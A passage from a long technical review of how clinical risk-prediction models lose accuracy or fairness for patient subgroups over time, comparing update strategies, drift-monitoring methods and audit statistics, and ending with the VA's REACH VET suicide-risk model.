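| Latest batch | 0.60–0.61 | 13 | 17 | 20 | 19 |
| Random subset | 0.64–0.65 | 17 | 13 | 15 | 17 |
| All past data | 0.64–0.65 | 16 | 12 | 17 | 17 |

The article's table only partly supports its statement that retraining on the latest batch consistently widened the gaps between groups. For sex, this strategy had the smallest gap of the four. For age, education and income, it had a larger gap than retraining on all past data. Compared with no retraining, its gap was smaller for education, the same for income and slightly larger for age.

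All of these differences are uncertain. The datasets had between 99 and 181 patients, so a typical batch had about 17 to 30 patients, perhaps half of them girls. Chance inflates absolute gaps in groups this small, and the table gives no margins of error.

The random subset is the most informative comparison because it was about as large as the latest batch but gave a higher AUROC. This may be because its weeks came from more patients. Several weeks from one child are similar, so they are less useful for training than weeks from different children. The result therefore does not show that older data were better in themselves.

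### Predictions that change with each update

Two models with the same AUROC can give the same patient different predictions. To measure this, Bilionis and colleagues counted how often a patient's prediction changed from one update to the next. They also retrained each model on random resamples of its data and measured how often the resulting versions agreed. Retraining on all past data gave the most consistent predictions.

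They also tested abstention, in which the program makes no prediction for a week that differs too much from the training data and leaves the decision to a clinician.

| Share of patients | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| More than 20% of predictions changed between updates | 5.2% | 4.2% |
| Agreement between versions fell below 75% at some point | 12.9% | 9.7% |
| The program withheld more than 10% of predictions | 6.8% | 5.9% |

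Predictions were less stable for girls on both measures. They were also less stable for older children and those from households with lower income or less education. If half the participants were girls, the sex difference amounts to about two children in the first row and eight in the second, so it needs confirmation in a larger study.

The article's text and table are also inconsistent about abstention. Boys were more affected according to the text, but the table has the higher figure for girls. Both show that the program withheld predictions more often for children from households with lower income (8.4%, compared with 5.3% for higher income) or less education (8.0%, compared with 5.5%).

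Abstention narrowed the income gaps in one dataset. In another, it widened the age gap in sensitivity but narrowed the age gap in how often the model flagged patients. The researchers excluded weeks with withheld predictions when calculating these gaps, so a gap can narrow just because the hardest cases are left out. Patients whose predictions are withheld may be safer with a clinician's judgement than with a poor prediction, but they miss the benefit others get from the model.

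### Whether more data help a small group

A hospital with few patients from a particular group might add records from elsewhere to its training data. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) tried this in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, using data from 12 US hospitals in an intensive care database. They trained a model on 1,000 patients from one hospital, added 1,000 from another and measured accuracy on 400 patients from the first.

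The effects of adding data differed by racial group. At one hospital, adding data from any source improved accuracy overall and for White and Black patients, but almost always reduced it for those recorded as "Other". Even extra patients from the same hospital sometimes made predictions worse for a group. Choosing the source with the most patients from the target group did not reliably help that group, and neither did choosing the source whose patients were most similar.

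A better guide was how closely the share of the group that the model flagged matched the share that had the outcome. If 10% of a group have the outcome and a model flags 30%, at least 20% of its predictions for that group must be wrong, so accuracy cannot exceed 80%. Adding data helped when it brought these two shares closer together. However, a hospital needs outcome data from enough members of the group to use this rule, and it lacks those data.

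The researchers also recalibrated the models with isotonic regression on 200 patients. They report that combining recalibration with added data improved the worst results, but in their figures this is true only for White patients. With the worst choice of added hospital, accuracy changed as follows:

| | Without recalibration | With recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| White patients | −3.4 points | +1.2 points |
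| Black patients | −4.1 points | −5.9 points |
| Other patients | −3.4 points | −13.0 points |

The difference for Black patients is within the study's margin of error, but the difference for "Other" patients is much larger. This is probably because a group making up 5% of patients would contribute only about ten of the 200 used for recalibration, so the majority would determine the correction.

Some of the study's group results are based on very few people. When the researchers added emergency patients to a model for urgent admissions in MIMIC-IV, accuracy fell by 4.2 percentage points for Black patients and rose by 1.6 for White patients. But the urgent admissions included only 17 Black patients, so each one accounts for nearly six percentage points of that group's accuracy. The study also defined its data sources by hospital and type of admission, so it does not show what happens when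 a hospital adds its own older records.

Changing the training method is not an easy substitute for data. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared ordinary training on all patients with alternatives including a separate model for each group, training on equal numbers from each group, and methods that concentrate on the group with the worst results. None of the alternatives consistently did better than ordinary training across five prediction tasks.

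There were exceptions. When models predicted deaths in one hospital system, equal sampling roughly halved the average calibration error for Black patients, from 0.65 percentage points. Separate models improved calibration for patients under 45. But some methods meant to help the worst-served age group reduced performance, particularly for younger patients. The researchers conclude that substantial improvements for a group may require more data on that group or a less noisy prediction task.

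### Further training without forgetting

Some hospitals cannot retrain a model on all past data because privacy rules or costs prevent them from keeping it. They can continue training the existing model on new data, but it may then lose what it had learned, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025) warn in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* that a model may forget rare conditions or particular patient groups. The risk is higher for groups with few members in the new data.

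Ceccon, Fabris and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness Evolution in Continual Learning for Medical Imaging*, measured sex and age gaps while a model learned to recognise new diseases on chest X-rays. They trained it in five stages, each with two or three diseases. The "Learning without Forgetting" method penalises the model for departing from the previous model's predictions about earlier diseases. The "Pseudo-Label" method uses the previous model to label the new images for those diseases, then trains the new model on these labels as if they were correct.

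The table shows the final results for one of the two datasets. The gaps are differences in sensitivity, in percentage points, averaged over all diseases.

| | AUROC | Men minus women | Under 20 minus over 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All diseases at once | 0.78 | +0.8 | +14.8 |
| New data only, no protection | 0.55 | +0.2 | +1.4 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 0.68 | +2.8 | +5.9 |
| Pseudo-Label | 0.69 | +0.1 | +6.1 |

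Ceccon and colleagues prefer Pseudo-Label because it had the highest AUROC of the continual methods and almost no gap between male and female patients. A small gap is not enough on its own, since the model in the second row had small gaps because it was barely better than guessing for everyone.

The averages can also hide large gaps. If sensitivity were 10 points higher in men for one disease and 10 points higher in women for another, the average gap would be zero. Pseudo-Label also risks repeating the old model's errors, because a disease that the old model tended to miss in women would often be missing from the women's labels used to train the new one. The experiment measured how gaps change as a model learns new diseases. It didn't add later patients, so it can't show how gaps change as medical practice does.

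### Making data from different years look alike

TeDi-BERT was designed to give older and newer medical text similar embeddings. Researchers have applied the same idea to patient records, hoping models will rely on patterns that do not change.

*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, 2022) tested several such methods on intensive care patients in MIMIC-IV. Some made the averages and correlations in a neural network's internal representations similar across periods. Another trained the network to keep a classifier from identifying the period, as TeDi-BERT does. The domain generalization methods used only data from patients from 2008 to 2016. The domain adaptation methods also used the inputs, but not the outcomes, of up to 1,500 patients from 2017 to 2019.

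The methods performed about as well as ordinary training on the same years. Sepsis was the outcome with the largest decline. The table gives results for 2017–2019 patients at a threshold of 10%, scaled to 100 patients of whom 11 develop sepsis.

| Training data | Missed cases among 11 | False alarms among 89 |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010 | 5 | 32 |
| 2008–2016 | 3 | 29 |
| 2008–2016, with domain adaptation | 3 | 28 |
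| 2017–2019 | 4 | 23 |

Using more years of data helped far more than adapting the representations. One reason may be that adaptation works badly when the outcome rate changes. If heart attack diagnoses become more common among women, recent patients should look different from earlier ones, and a method that makes them look alike removes useful information. Changes in the patient population could cause a similar problem, and the share of White patients in this database fell from 75% to 61% between the first and last periods.

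The article gives no results by sex, race or age. Comparisons between these groups would have been imprecise, because the test set contained only about 114 sepsis cases from the last period. If women had sepsis as often as men, about 47 of those cases were in women, and the model's measured sensitivity for women would typically vary by six percentage points by chance.

Guo and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to using these methods without knowing what kind of shift has occurred. *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records* (2023) addressed a known shift, the change of US diagnosis codes in October 2015. Its method made the codes from before and after the change more similar, and did the same for the model's internal representations. Each step contributed a little, since removing either one lowered AUROC from 0.619 to between 0.603 and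 0.606.

### Starting from a model pretrained on many records

A pretrained model first learns general patterns from many patients' records and then serves as the starting point for specific predictions. *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift* (Guo, Steinberg and colleagues, 2023) describes one built at Stanford. It learned to predict the next day's medical codes in a patient's record from those of earlier days. The researchers then froze the model and used its summary of each patient as the input to a simple logistic regression. For comparison, they applied the same kind of regression to a plain list of each patient's recorded facts.

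The pretrained model and the comparison model were both trained on admissions from 2009 to 2012 and tested on later years. In the tasks where performance declined noticeably, AUROC fell by an average of 3% for the pretrained model and 7% for the comparison model after five to nine years. For predicting a move to intensive care, the declines by 2017–2021 were 3.3% and 8.0%, respectively.

The advantage did not hold for every outcome. For readmission, the pretrained model's AUROC fell by 7.3% and the comparison model's by 4.4%. The pretrained model was also sometimes less well calibrated than the comparison model.

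The article reports no results by sex, race or age. Pretraining could help a small group because the model also learns from patients who never had the outcome, so the final regression may need fewer examples. *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model* (2024) notes that earlier work found pretrained models more robust across time and patient groups, but this does not establish that the performance gap between two groups stays stable over time.

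Pretraining could also put a group at a disadvantage. The Stanford model learned only from patients with at least three days of recorded care in the chosen period, so people who rarely see a doctor had less influence on it. Pretraining also doesn't adjust a model for a new diagnostic threshold. In the heart attack example, the model's final regression would still predict the old rate for women until someone refitted it to new diagnoses.

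### The options side by side

| Strategy | Recent data needed | Evidence by patient group | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the model alone | None | Sex gaps in accuracy widened in all three veterans' surgery models | Errors remain and may grow |
| Correct the average risk | A count of outcomes | Worked example only | Can make a well-calibrated group's predictions worse |
| Recalibrate for everyone | Outcomes at all levels of risk | Narrowed the widened sex gaps for readmission in veterans, but not for pneumonia | The largest group determines the correction |
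| Recalibrate by group | Outcomes in every group | Kapash and colleagues: average calibration error 72% lower after simulated shifts | Noisy for small groups; copies missed diagnoses into predictions |
| Retrain on recent data | Full records of recent patients | Bilionis and colleagues: smallest sex gap, but larger age, education and income gaps than with all data | Few patients; less consistent predictions |
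| Retrain on all data | Full records, old and new | Bilionis and colleagues: most consistent predictions | Old diagnostic habits dilute new ones |
| Add data from elsewhere | Outcomes from local patients, to check the effect | Tan and colleagues: helped some racial groups and harmed others | Overall gains can hide a group's loss |
| Continue training on new data | New records or images | Ceccon and colleagues: sex and age gaps depended on the method | Forgetting; old errors passed on as labels |
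| Adapt representations | Inputs, sometimes without outcomes | None in Guo and colleagues (2022) | No clear gain over ordinary training |
| Start from a pretrained model | Outcomes for the final step | None in Guo and colleagues (2023) | Faster decline for readmission; mixed calibration |

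## Detecting a subgroup's decline and checking whether an update helped

Most monitoring combines all patients, so a hospital can miss a decline in a model's accuracy for a small group and not know that the model needs updating. Monitoring each group separately avoids this problem, but a small group has few outcomes to measure in any one period, which also makes it hard to judge whether an update helped.

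### The steps of monitoring

Monitoring a model by patient group takes five steps.

1. The hospital chooses the groups and the measures to follow.
2. It waits for outcomes. For a model that predicts readmission within 30 days, this takes at least 30 days.
3. It calculates each measure for each group over a set period or number of patients.
4. It tests whether a measure has moved further than chance would explain.
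5. If so, staff look for the cause and decide how to respond.

The right measure depends on what staff do with the score. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) consider three cases. For a readmission score that triggers extra support after discharge, they put missed cases first, because a missed patient goes without that support. They also put missed cases first for a sepsis alarm, but measure them at a fixed alarm rate, since nurses start to ignore alarms that sound too often. For a score that estimates the risk of dying in hospital, they put calibration first, because doctors use the number itself when they decide on intensive care or talk to families.

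Finding the cause of a gap is hard to automate. KAISEN, the auditing system that Roy and colleagues built, includes a program that attributes a gap either to the model's use of misleading inputs or to wrongly recorded outcomes. They tested it on simulated patients, so they knew the true cause of each gap. The program was right in all 144 cases when at most one cause was present and they had specified which inputs it should examine. In 48 other cases, the model's use of misleading inputs was the cause, but they specified the wrong inputs to examine. The program reported no problem in 36 of these cases and attributed the gap to the recorded outcomes in the other 12. A hospital that relied on such a program could correct its records when it should have corrected the model.

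### How drift detectors work

For the veterans' surgery models, Davis and colleagues combined a dynamic calibration curve with a drift detector called Adwin (short for "adaptive windowing").

The dynamic calibration curve uses the two-number formula for recalibration, but the program adjusts the two numbers slightly after each new outcome so that the curve follows the model's recent performance. The distance between the model's prediction and the curve is the estimated calibration error. For example, if the model predicts a 10% risk and 7% of patients with that prediction have recently had the outcome, the estimated error is 3 percentage points.

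Adwin keeps a list of the model's recent errors and divides it into an older and a newer part at many different points, so the hospital doesn't have to decide in advance how many months of data to compare. If the average error in the newer part is higher by more than chance would explain, Adwin raises an alarm and drops the older part. The remaining errors come from patients treated since the change, and Davis and colleagues used those patients' data to recalibrate the model.

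That study used one curve for all patients. Women had about 9% of the operations, so if the calibration error rose by 3 points among women only, the average error would rise by less than 0.3 points. A separate curve for women would show the full 3-point rise, but collecting the same number of patients would take about 11 times as long.

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, comes from industrial quality control. It adds up small deviations over time:

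C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + (S_t − μ₀) − κ)

S_t is the latest measurement, such as a subgroup gap, and μ₀ is its expected value. The allowance κ is a small deviation that the chart ignores at each measurement. C_t is the running total, which cannot fall below zero. The chart raises an alarm when C_t reaches a threshold h.

Suppose the expected gap is 20 percentage points, the allowance is 0.5 and the threshold is 31. If the gap widens to 28 points and stays there, each period adds 7.5 to the total, which passes the threshold and triggers the alarm in the fifth period. A gap of 28 points might be unremarkable in a single period, but five in a row are unlikely to be due to chance.

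A chart of this kind can also track a model's sensitivity for one group. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) simulated a decline for particular groups using 200 batches of 1,000 resampled cases. The charts detected lasting declines quickly, with few false alarms.

### False alarms and delay in KAISEN

Roy and colleagues ran into more problems when they applied a CUSUM to a subgroup gap. In 48 simulation runs, three for each of 16 diseases, they compared patients who were uninsured or on Medicaid with commercially insured patients. The gap was the larger of the two groups' differences in sensitivity and in false alarm rate, measured once for every 1,200 patients.

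The researchers used the first eight measurements to set the expected gap and the alarm threshold, trying thresholds of four, six and eight times the standard deviation of those measurements. At the twentieth measurement, they began to lower the predicted risks of the uninsured and Medicaid patients, so that the model missed more of their cases.

| Threshold | Changes detected, out of 48 | Average delay when detected | False alarms |
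|---|---|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations | 41 | 1,800 patients | 59 (one per 10 measurements) |
| 6 standard deviations | 40 | 3,000 patients | 27 (one per 21) |
| 8 standard deviations | 38 | 3,400 patients | 11 (one per 52) |

Raising the threshold greatly reduced false alarms, but the chart missed a few more changes and took longer to detect the others. The average delays exclude runs in which the chart never raised an alarm, so they make detection at the strict thresholds look faster than it was.

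The errors were concentrated in particular simulated populations. The researchers used three sets of random numbers, each for all 16 diseases. At the middle threshold, all 27 false alarms came from one set, and seven of the eight missed changes came from another. The set with the missed changes had the most erratic early measurements, which raised its threshold and made real changes harder to detect. Three sets are too few to confirm the pattern, but it suggests that a threshold that works in one hospital may fail in another.

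A short baseline probably explains part of the problem. The early measurements had a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, so the average of eight would typically be off by about 1.8 points. The allowance was only 0.5 points, so if the expected gap were 1.8 points too low, the running total would grow by about 1.3 points per measurement even with no real change. After 12 measurements it would be halfway to the middle threshold, which averaged 31 points, and ordinary variation could push it over. A longer baseline or a larger allowance would reduce such false alarms, although a larger allowance would also delay real alarms.

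The simulated outcomes were common, affecting 17% to 38% of patients. At the lower rate, each measurement included roughly 60 cases among the uninsured and Medicaid patients. If only 1% of patients had the outcome, a hospital would need about 20,000 patients per measurement to include as many cases from these groups.

### Too few outcomes in a single quarter

The veterans' data illustrate how quickly a large study runs out of cases. Women had about 3,700 operations a quarter, and at most about 1% of these women died within 30 days, which gives roughly 37 deaths. Sensitivity depends only on these 37 patients. Its 95% margin of error is

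1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the sensitivity and n is the number of patients with the outcome. For a sensitivity of 80%, this gives 13 percentage points either way. A model that flagged 80% of the women who died in one quarter could have a true sensitivity of anything from 67% to 93%.

The next table extends the calculation to the other two outcomes, pneumonia and readmission, using women's approximate sensitivity in the 2013 test data. The numbers of cases are calculated from the overall outcome rates. Women's true rates were lower, so the true margins are wider.

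| Outcome within 30 days | Women with the outcome per quarter | Sensitivity | Margin, one quarter | Margin, one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 37 | 80% | ±13 points | ±6 points |
| Pneumonia | 85 | 55% | ±11 points | ±5 points |
| Readmission | 315 | 56% | ±5 points | ±3 points |

Switching to another measure may not help. With 37 expected deaths, chance alone can move women's O:E ratio from 1.0 to anywhere between about 0.7 and 1.3. Specificity can be estimated far more precisely, but it doesn't measure missed deaths.

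When a subgroup is small, a test that finds no change is weak evidence that nothing changed. In KAISEN's audit of simulated patients, the gap between age groups averaged 11 points and was not statistically significant for any of the 16 diseases. But the smallest age group had only about 30 cases, so the test could reliably detect only gaps of 33 points or more. Roy and colleagues recommend reporting this minimum detectable gap next to every measured gap. By the same formula, a comparison of two quarters with 37 deaths each could reliably detect only a change of about 26 points or more in a model's sensitivity for women.

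Pooling data from several quarters narrows the margin of error but delays detection of a decline. Suppose the death model's sensitivity for women suddenly falls from 80% to 60%. After one quarter, the average over the past year is still 75%, and the 5-point drop is within the 6-point margin. After two quarters the average is 70%, and the drop exceeds the margin. By then, the model has missed about 15 more women's deaths than it would have at 80% sensitivity.

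Developers updating a model face the same trade-off. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival for hospitalized COVID-19 patients* (2022) describes models that used the latest 2,000 patients for each update. The researchers chose that number because a shorter period might contain too few patients, while a longer one might not keep up with the pandemic. A group that made up 9% of those patients would include only 180 people.

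### Searching many groups at once

A hospital that follows five groups on four measures runs 20 tests a quarter. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the hospital will average one false alarm a quarter even when nothing has changed. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) point out in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* that any correction for these false alarms must account for both the number of groups and the repeated tests over time. Correcting for the 20 tests alone would widen the margin for women's deaths from 13 points to about 20.

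A hospital that lists groups in advance can also overlook a combination, such as older women with kidney disease. *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (Giobergia and de Alfaro, 2024) describes DriftInspector, a program that searches for such groups automatically.

1. Before the model goes into use, the program lists every combination of characteristics that covers at least a minimum share of the training data, such as 1%.
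2. It measures the model's accuracy for each group in a reference period.
3. It measures accuracy again in the current period and divides the change by its statistical uncertainty.
4. It raises an alarm if the result exceeds 5 for any group, and ranks the groups by this number.

The third step uses the formula

t = |μ_reference − μ_current| / √(v_reference + v_current)

where μ is the estimated accuracy and v is its variance, which grows as the group gets smaller.

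The cut-off has to be high because there are so many groups. The researchers tested the program on US census records of 48,842 people, in which it found 192,099 groups. At the usual cut-off of about 2, the program would flag more than 9,000 of them by chance in each comparison, while at 5 it would usually flag none by chance.

The task was to predict people's income bracket. In each run, the researchers picked one group and gradually changed the correct answers for some of its members. DriftInspector missed 15% of these changes and raised a false alarm in 2% of runs without a change. Six detectors that monitored only overall accuracy missed 25% to 46% of the changes, with Adwin among the worst at 45%. Most methods worked well when the affected group made up at least 10% of the population, so searching by group helped mainly with smaller groups.

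Unlike the search of insurance claims by Ji and colleagues, this one fixes its groups before the change and defines them using only facts available when the model makes its prediction. A hospital could therefore tell which new patients belong to an affected group. But the method still needs outcomes, and the researchers did not test it on medical data. It also cannot make up for a lack of cases. With a cut-off of 5, women's sensitivity for death would have to change by at least 33 points within a quarter to raise an alarm.

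### Warnings before outcomes are available

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment of Clinical AI Models*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) tried to detect harmful changes without waiting for outcomes. They used the records of 143,049 patients on general medical wards at seven Toronto hospitals from 2010 to August 2020. Every 24 hours, a neural network estimated each patient's risk of dying in hospital within the next two weeks.

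Their detector uses a statistical test to check whether the network's outputs for recent patients have a different distribution from its outputs for a reference set. The researchers chose this combination of outputs and test because it worked best on artificial changes they had made to the data. To find out when a change happened, they repeated the test every day on patients from the latest 14 days.

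The method can detect a change in the patients or their test results, because such changes usually alter the predictions. It cannot detect a change that affects only the outcome. In the earlier troponin example, a new limit raised the number of recorded heart attacks among women, but the model's prediction for each woman stayed the same, so this method would have raised no alarm. It can also raise an alarm when predictions rise because patients are sicker, even though the model is still accurate.

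Two of the hospitals switched to a high-sensitivity troponin test in February 2015, and the detector found no shift. This is weak evidence that heart attack models would stay accurate for women after such a switch, because troponin was one of 91 inputs to a model that predicted death, and the new test may hardly have changed its predictions.

The detector did find shifts at one hospital when the numbers of two other blood tests changed: BNP, a test for heart failure, and D-dimer, which helps rule out blood clots. The model's AUROC fell by very different amounts depending on the patient's diagnosis.

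| Change at the hospital | Diagnosis group | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| BNP tests | Nervous system diseases | −0.26 |
| BNP tests | Mental and neurodevelopmental disorders | −0.23 |
| D-dimer tests | Digestive diseases | −0.16 |
| D-dimer tests | Cancers and other tumours | −0.11 |
| D-dimer tests | Circulatory diseases | −0.09 |

These losses are large, but their precision is unclear. The researchers calculated margins of error by retraining the network from five random starting points, which leaves out chance variation among patients. That variation could be large, because a diagnosis group at one hospital may contain few deaths.

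The results by sex and age are less informative about drift. The model performed about equally well for women and men, and the detector found no significant shift by sex. It found shifts for patients under 65, with larger shifts at younger ages. But that experiment compared types of patients rather than time periods. Younger patients presumably have lower predicted risks of death, so a difference in predictions is not evidence that the model has become outdated.

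Moving the model between hospitals also affected age groups differently. When the researchers trained it at community hospitals and tested it at academic ones, AUROC fell by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or over. For younger patients, AUROC rose by 0.07 but the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) fell by 0.26. A hospital that monitored only AUROC would have concluded that the model had improved for younger patients.

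Pooling months of data can hide a shift. When the researchers treated the Covid-19 pandemic months as one block, they detected no shift, but the 14-day test detected one in April 2020, during the first wave and lockdown.

Subasri and colleagues also simulated updating the model whenever the detector raised an alarm. They report that during the pandemic the updated model's AUROC was 0.44 higher than a frozen model's. This figure is hard to believe, and the article may contain a misprint. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the frozen model's would have to be at most 0.56, barely better than guessing. But it was at least 0.75 in every diagnosis group for which the article's text gives a figure. The researchers report the gain only for all patients together, so the result doesn't show whether updating helped any group that had lost accuracy.

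### Outcomes that the model itself changes

Monitoring also becomes unreliable when the model works as intended. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 30 of whom would be readmitted without extra care. Staff arrange early appointments for all 100 and prevent 10 readmissions. The records now show 20 readmissions, so the model's positive predictive value appears to have dropped from 30% to 20%.

Appointments given to flagged patients can create a false subgroup gap if they prevent more readmissions in one group than in another. Suppose they prevent ten readmissions among 100 flagged men but only two among 100 flagged women, perhaps because more women cannot get time off from caring for relatives. The model will then seem to give more false alarms for men. This difference comes from the care, and an update that removed it would lower the predicted risks of men who still need appointments.

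Monitoring only patients who received no extra care can produce too many false alarms, as *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of confounding* (2022) explains. Untreated patients are mostly those with low predicted risks, and the mix changes as doctors' trust in the model changes. The paper also uses simulations to examine how too much trust in a model can delay the discovery that it has deteriorated.

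Another remedy is to give some untreated patients more weight. If a quarter of flagged patients of a certain kind go without an appointment, each of them counts four times, so together they represent the whole group. The method fails if every flagged patient gets an appointment, because no untreated patients are left to represent the group. A hospital can prevent this by assigning some appointments at random, but it would need to be confident that this was ethical.

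Feng and colleagues compared such methods in simulations of a readmission model that became less accurate after the 500th patient. They varied the size of the change, who was affected and whether it concerned patients with or without an appointment. A CUSUM that ignored the effect of appointments detected the change fastest when it affected everyone, because the positive predictive value had already dropped when the model went into use, but was among the slowest in other settings.

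The most reliable method checked whether predicted risks were more extreme than the actual risks in any of several groups. It detected changes faster than methods based on average predictive values, particularly when a change was small or affected fewer patients. It worked about as well with ordinary records as with randomly assigned appointments, but using ordinary records requires assuming that they contain every fact about the patient that influenced both the appointment and the outcome. Hospitals cannot verify this. An alarm may also mean that the model was badly calibrated for a group from the start. The affected groups in the simulations made up at least 35% of patients, so the results may not apply to a group as small as women in the veterans' data.

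### Judging an update afterwards

Once a hospital has updated a model for some time, it can ask whether the gap between groups is smaller than it would have been without the updates. Ceross and Zhu study how reliably an audit can answer this. The hospital keeps a copy of the frozen model and runs both versions on the same new patients, whom it has not used for training or for any decision about updating. The average change in the absolute gap is

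D = (100/T) × Σ (|g_updated,t| − |g_frozen,t|)

Here g is the difference between two groups' sensitivities, or between their false positive rates, in period t. T is the number of periods, and the factor of 100 converts proportions into percentage points. A negative D means updating narrowed the gap on average.

Suppose the frozen model's gap is 10 points in the first quarter and 12 in the second, and the updated model's gap is 6 and then 14. D is the average of −4 and +2, or −1. Updating narrowed the gap on average but widened it in the second quarter.

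The vertical bars remove the gap's sign, so small gaps tend to look too large. If two groups have the same true sensitivity, samples might show a gap of +3 points in one quarter and −3 in the next. These average to 0, but their absolute values average to 3.

In Ceross and Zhu's example, the frozen model has a sensitivity of 50% in both groups. Updating raises it to 55% in one group, so the true gap grows by 5 points. With 500 people with the outcome in the smaller group and 2,000 in the larger, the frozen model's gap looks 1.99 points too large on average and the updated model's only 0.04 points. The audit therefore estimates the rise at 3.05 points instead of 5. Smaller groups make the error worse:

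| People with the outcome per period | Frozen model's average measured gap (true gap 0) | Updated model's average measured gap (true gap 5) | Average estimated rise (true rise 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 and 100 | 8.9 | 9.8 | 0.9 |
| 100 and 400 | 4.5 | 6.1 | 1.7 |
| 500 and 2,000 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |

The 37 deaths a quarter among women veterans fall between the first two rows. Auditing ten quarters instead of one would make the estimate about three times as precise, but it would still centre on the wrong value. A hospital could avoid this bias by keeping the sign of each gap, as Davis and colleagues did. It would then have to state which group is ahead, because a gap that goes from −5 to +5 changes by 10 points but stays the same size.

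An audit must also report its uncertainty. Ceross and Zhu counted a change as meaningful if it exceeded 0.5 percentage points, and reached a conclusion only if the whole 95% interval lay below −0.5, above +0.5 or between the two. They compared ways of calculating the interval from 10,000 random resamples of the audit data. The percentile method takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. The basic method mirrors that range around the original estimate. If the estimate is −2 and the percentile interval runs from −3 to +0.5, the basic interval runs from −4.5 to −1. The intervals are equally wide, but only the basic one supports the conclusion that the gap has narrowed, because it lies entirely below −0.5.

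The methods were tested in 2,000 simulated audits of sensitivity gaps. Each audit covered ten periods, with 1,250 people in each period. A third method used smaller resamples.

| Interval method | Interval contained the true change | Correct conclusions | Wrong conclusions | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 92.20% | 78 | 3 | 1,919 |
| Basic | 84.55% | 376 | 43 | 1,581 |
| Basic, smaller resamples | 78.55% | 508 | 64 | 1,428 |

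Switching from the percentile to the basic method raised the number of correct conclusions from 78 to 376 and the number of wrong ones from 3 to 43. Among audits that reached a conclusion, the share that were wrong rose from about 4% to 10%. Thirteen of the wrong conclusions were that updating had reduced the gap. In one audit, updating had widened the gap by 2.1 points, but the estimate showed it narrowing by 1.9 points, and the method with smaller resamples led to the conclusion that the gap had narrowed.

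With the most cautious method, 96% of audits were inconclusive, even though each included 12,500 people. A hospital could be tempted to try several methods and report the one that produces a conclusive result. Ceross and Zhu recommend setting the margin before seeing the results and justifying the choice of method. They also warn against presenting an inconclusive audit as evidence that there is no problem.

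These audits are simulations of logistic regression models, and Ceross and Zhu have not tested their recommendations in a working hospital. The ranking of the methods also varied between settings. In a real audit, the model would also affect care, because staff act on the updated model's flags but not the frozen model's. If they prevent a complication in a patient whom only the updated model flagged, the records will show a false alarm by the updated model and a correct prediction by the frozen one.

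A correct value of D can still mislead, because the gap also narrows when an update simply makes the model worse for the better-served group. An update can also improve one measure without improving another. When Roy and colleagues recalibrated their simulated models separately for each insurance group, calibration improved in 33 of 48 runs, but the gap in error rates narrowed in only 19. An audit therefore has to report each group's own sensitivity and false positive rate under both versions of the model.

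Ceross and Zhu found an example in US census data from 29 states, using models that predict whether a person has a job. When every record counted equally, updating narrowed the gap in false positive rates between Black and White people by an average of 0.69 percentage points. When they weighted the records to represent the population, the gap in the same predictions widened by 0.53 points. The updated model had a higher false positive rate for Black people than the frozen one under both methods, by 0.56 points with equal weights and 1.06 points with population weights.

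## What has happened to deployed systems, and who must maintain them

Hospitals have used some risk models for years, and public records describe complaints about these models, pauses in their use and replacements. No hospital, agency or vendor appears to have published a deployed model's accuracy for each patient group year by year. The known cases are therefore better evidence of how organisations respond to a suspected failure than of how much fairness drift occurs in use.

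### A suicide-risk model in use since 2017

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs REACH VET, a programme that uses a risk model to find patients who may need extra help to prevent suicide. The VA had relied on clinicians' judgement and questionnaires, which miss many people. In *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*, McCarthy reports that 72% of suicides occurred among patients who had reported no suicidal thoughts when asked a standard question.

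VA researchers built the first version, a logistic regression with 381 inputs, from 2009 to 2011 records of everyone who died by suicide and a 1% sample of the patients who survived each month. They then cut the inputs to 61 with a method that shrinks the weights of weak or overlapping inputs, some to zero.

Since early 2017, the VA has run the model every month and flagged the 0.1% of patients at each facility with the highest predicted risk. A coordinator alerts each patient's clinician, who reviews the patient's care and gets in touch. Staff tried to contact 43% of flagged patients in March 2017 and 99% by September 2021.

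McCarthy reports that flagged patients kept more appointments, made more safety plans, and had fewer psychiatric admissions and fewer recorded suicide attempts. Neither the first evaluation nor a later one found a significant effect on deaths.

In *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET*, Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025) applied the 61-input model to data from five months of 2018. The table gives their monthly averages.

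| | All VA patients | Flagged patients | Flagged share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 6,277,109 | 6,276 | 0.1% |
| Deaths by suicide within 30 days | 179 | 3.4 | 1.9% |
| Deaths or attempts within 30 days | 2,236 | 325 | 14.5% |

The model failed to flag about 98% of the patients who died by suicide. Suicide is so rare that even a perfect model would have flagged 35 people for each death, but this one flagged more than 1,800. It was much better at identifying people who would attempt suicide, although the researchers had not trained it to do that.

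The VA set REACH VET's weights in 2017 and left them unchanged until June 2025. It is unclear whether the model got worse during that time. During development, the suicide rate among the 0.1% of patients with the highest predicted risk was 30 times the average. In the 2018 data, it was 19 times the rate among other patients, with a 95% confidence interval from 12 to 31. The earlier figure also came from the version with 381 inputs, so the two figures do not establish a decline.

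### The 2024 investigation

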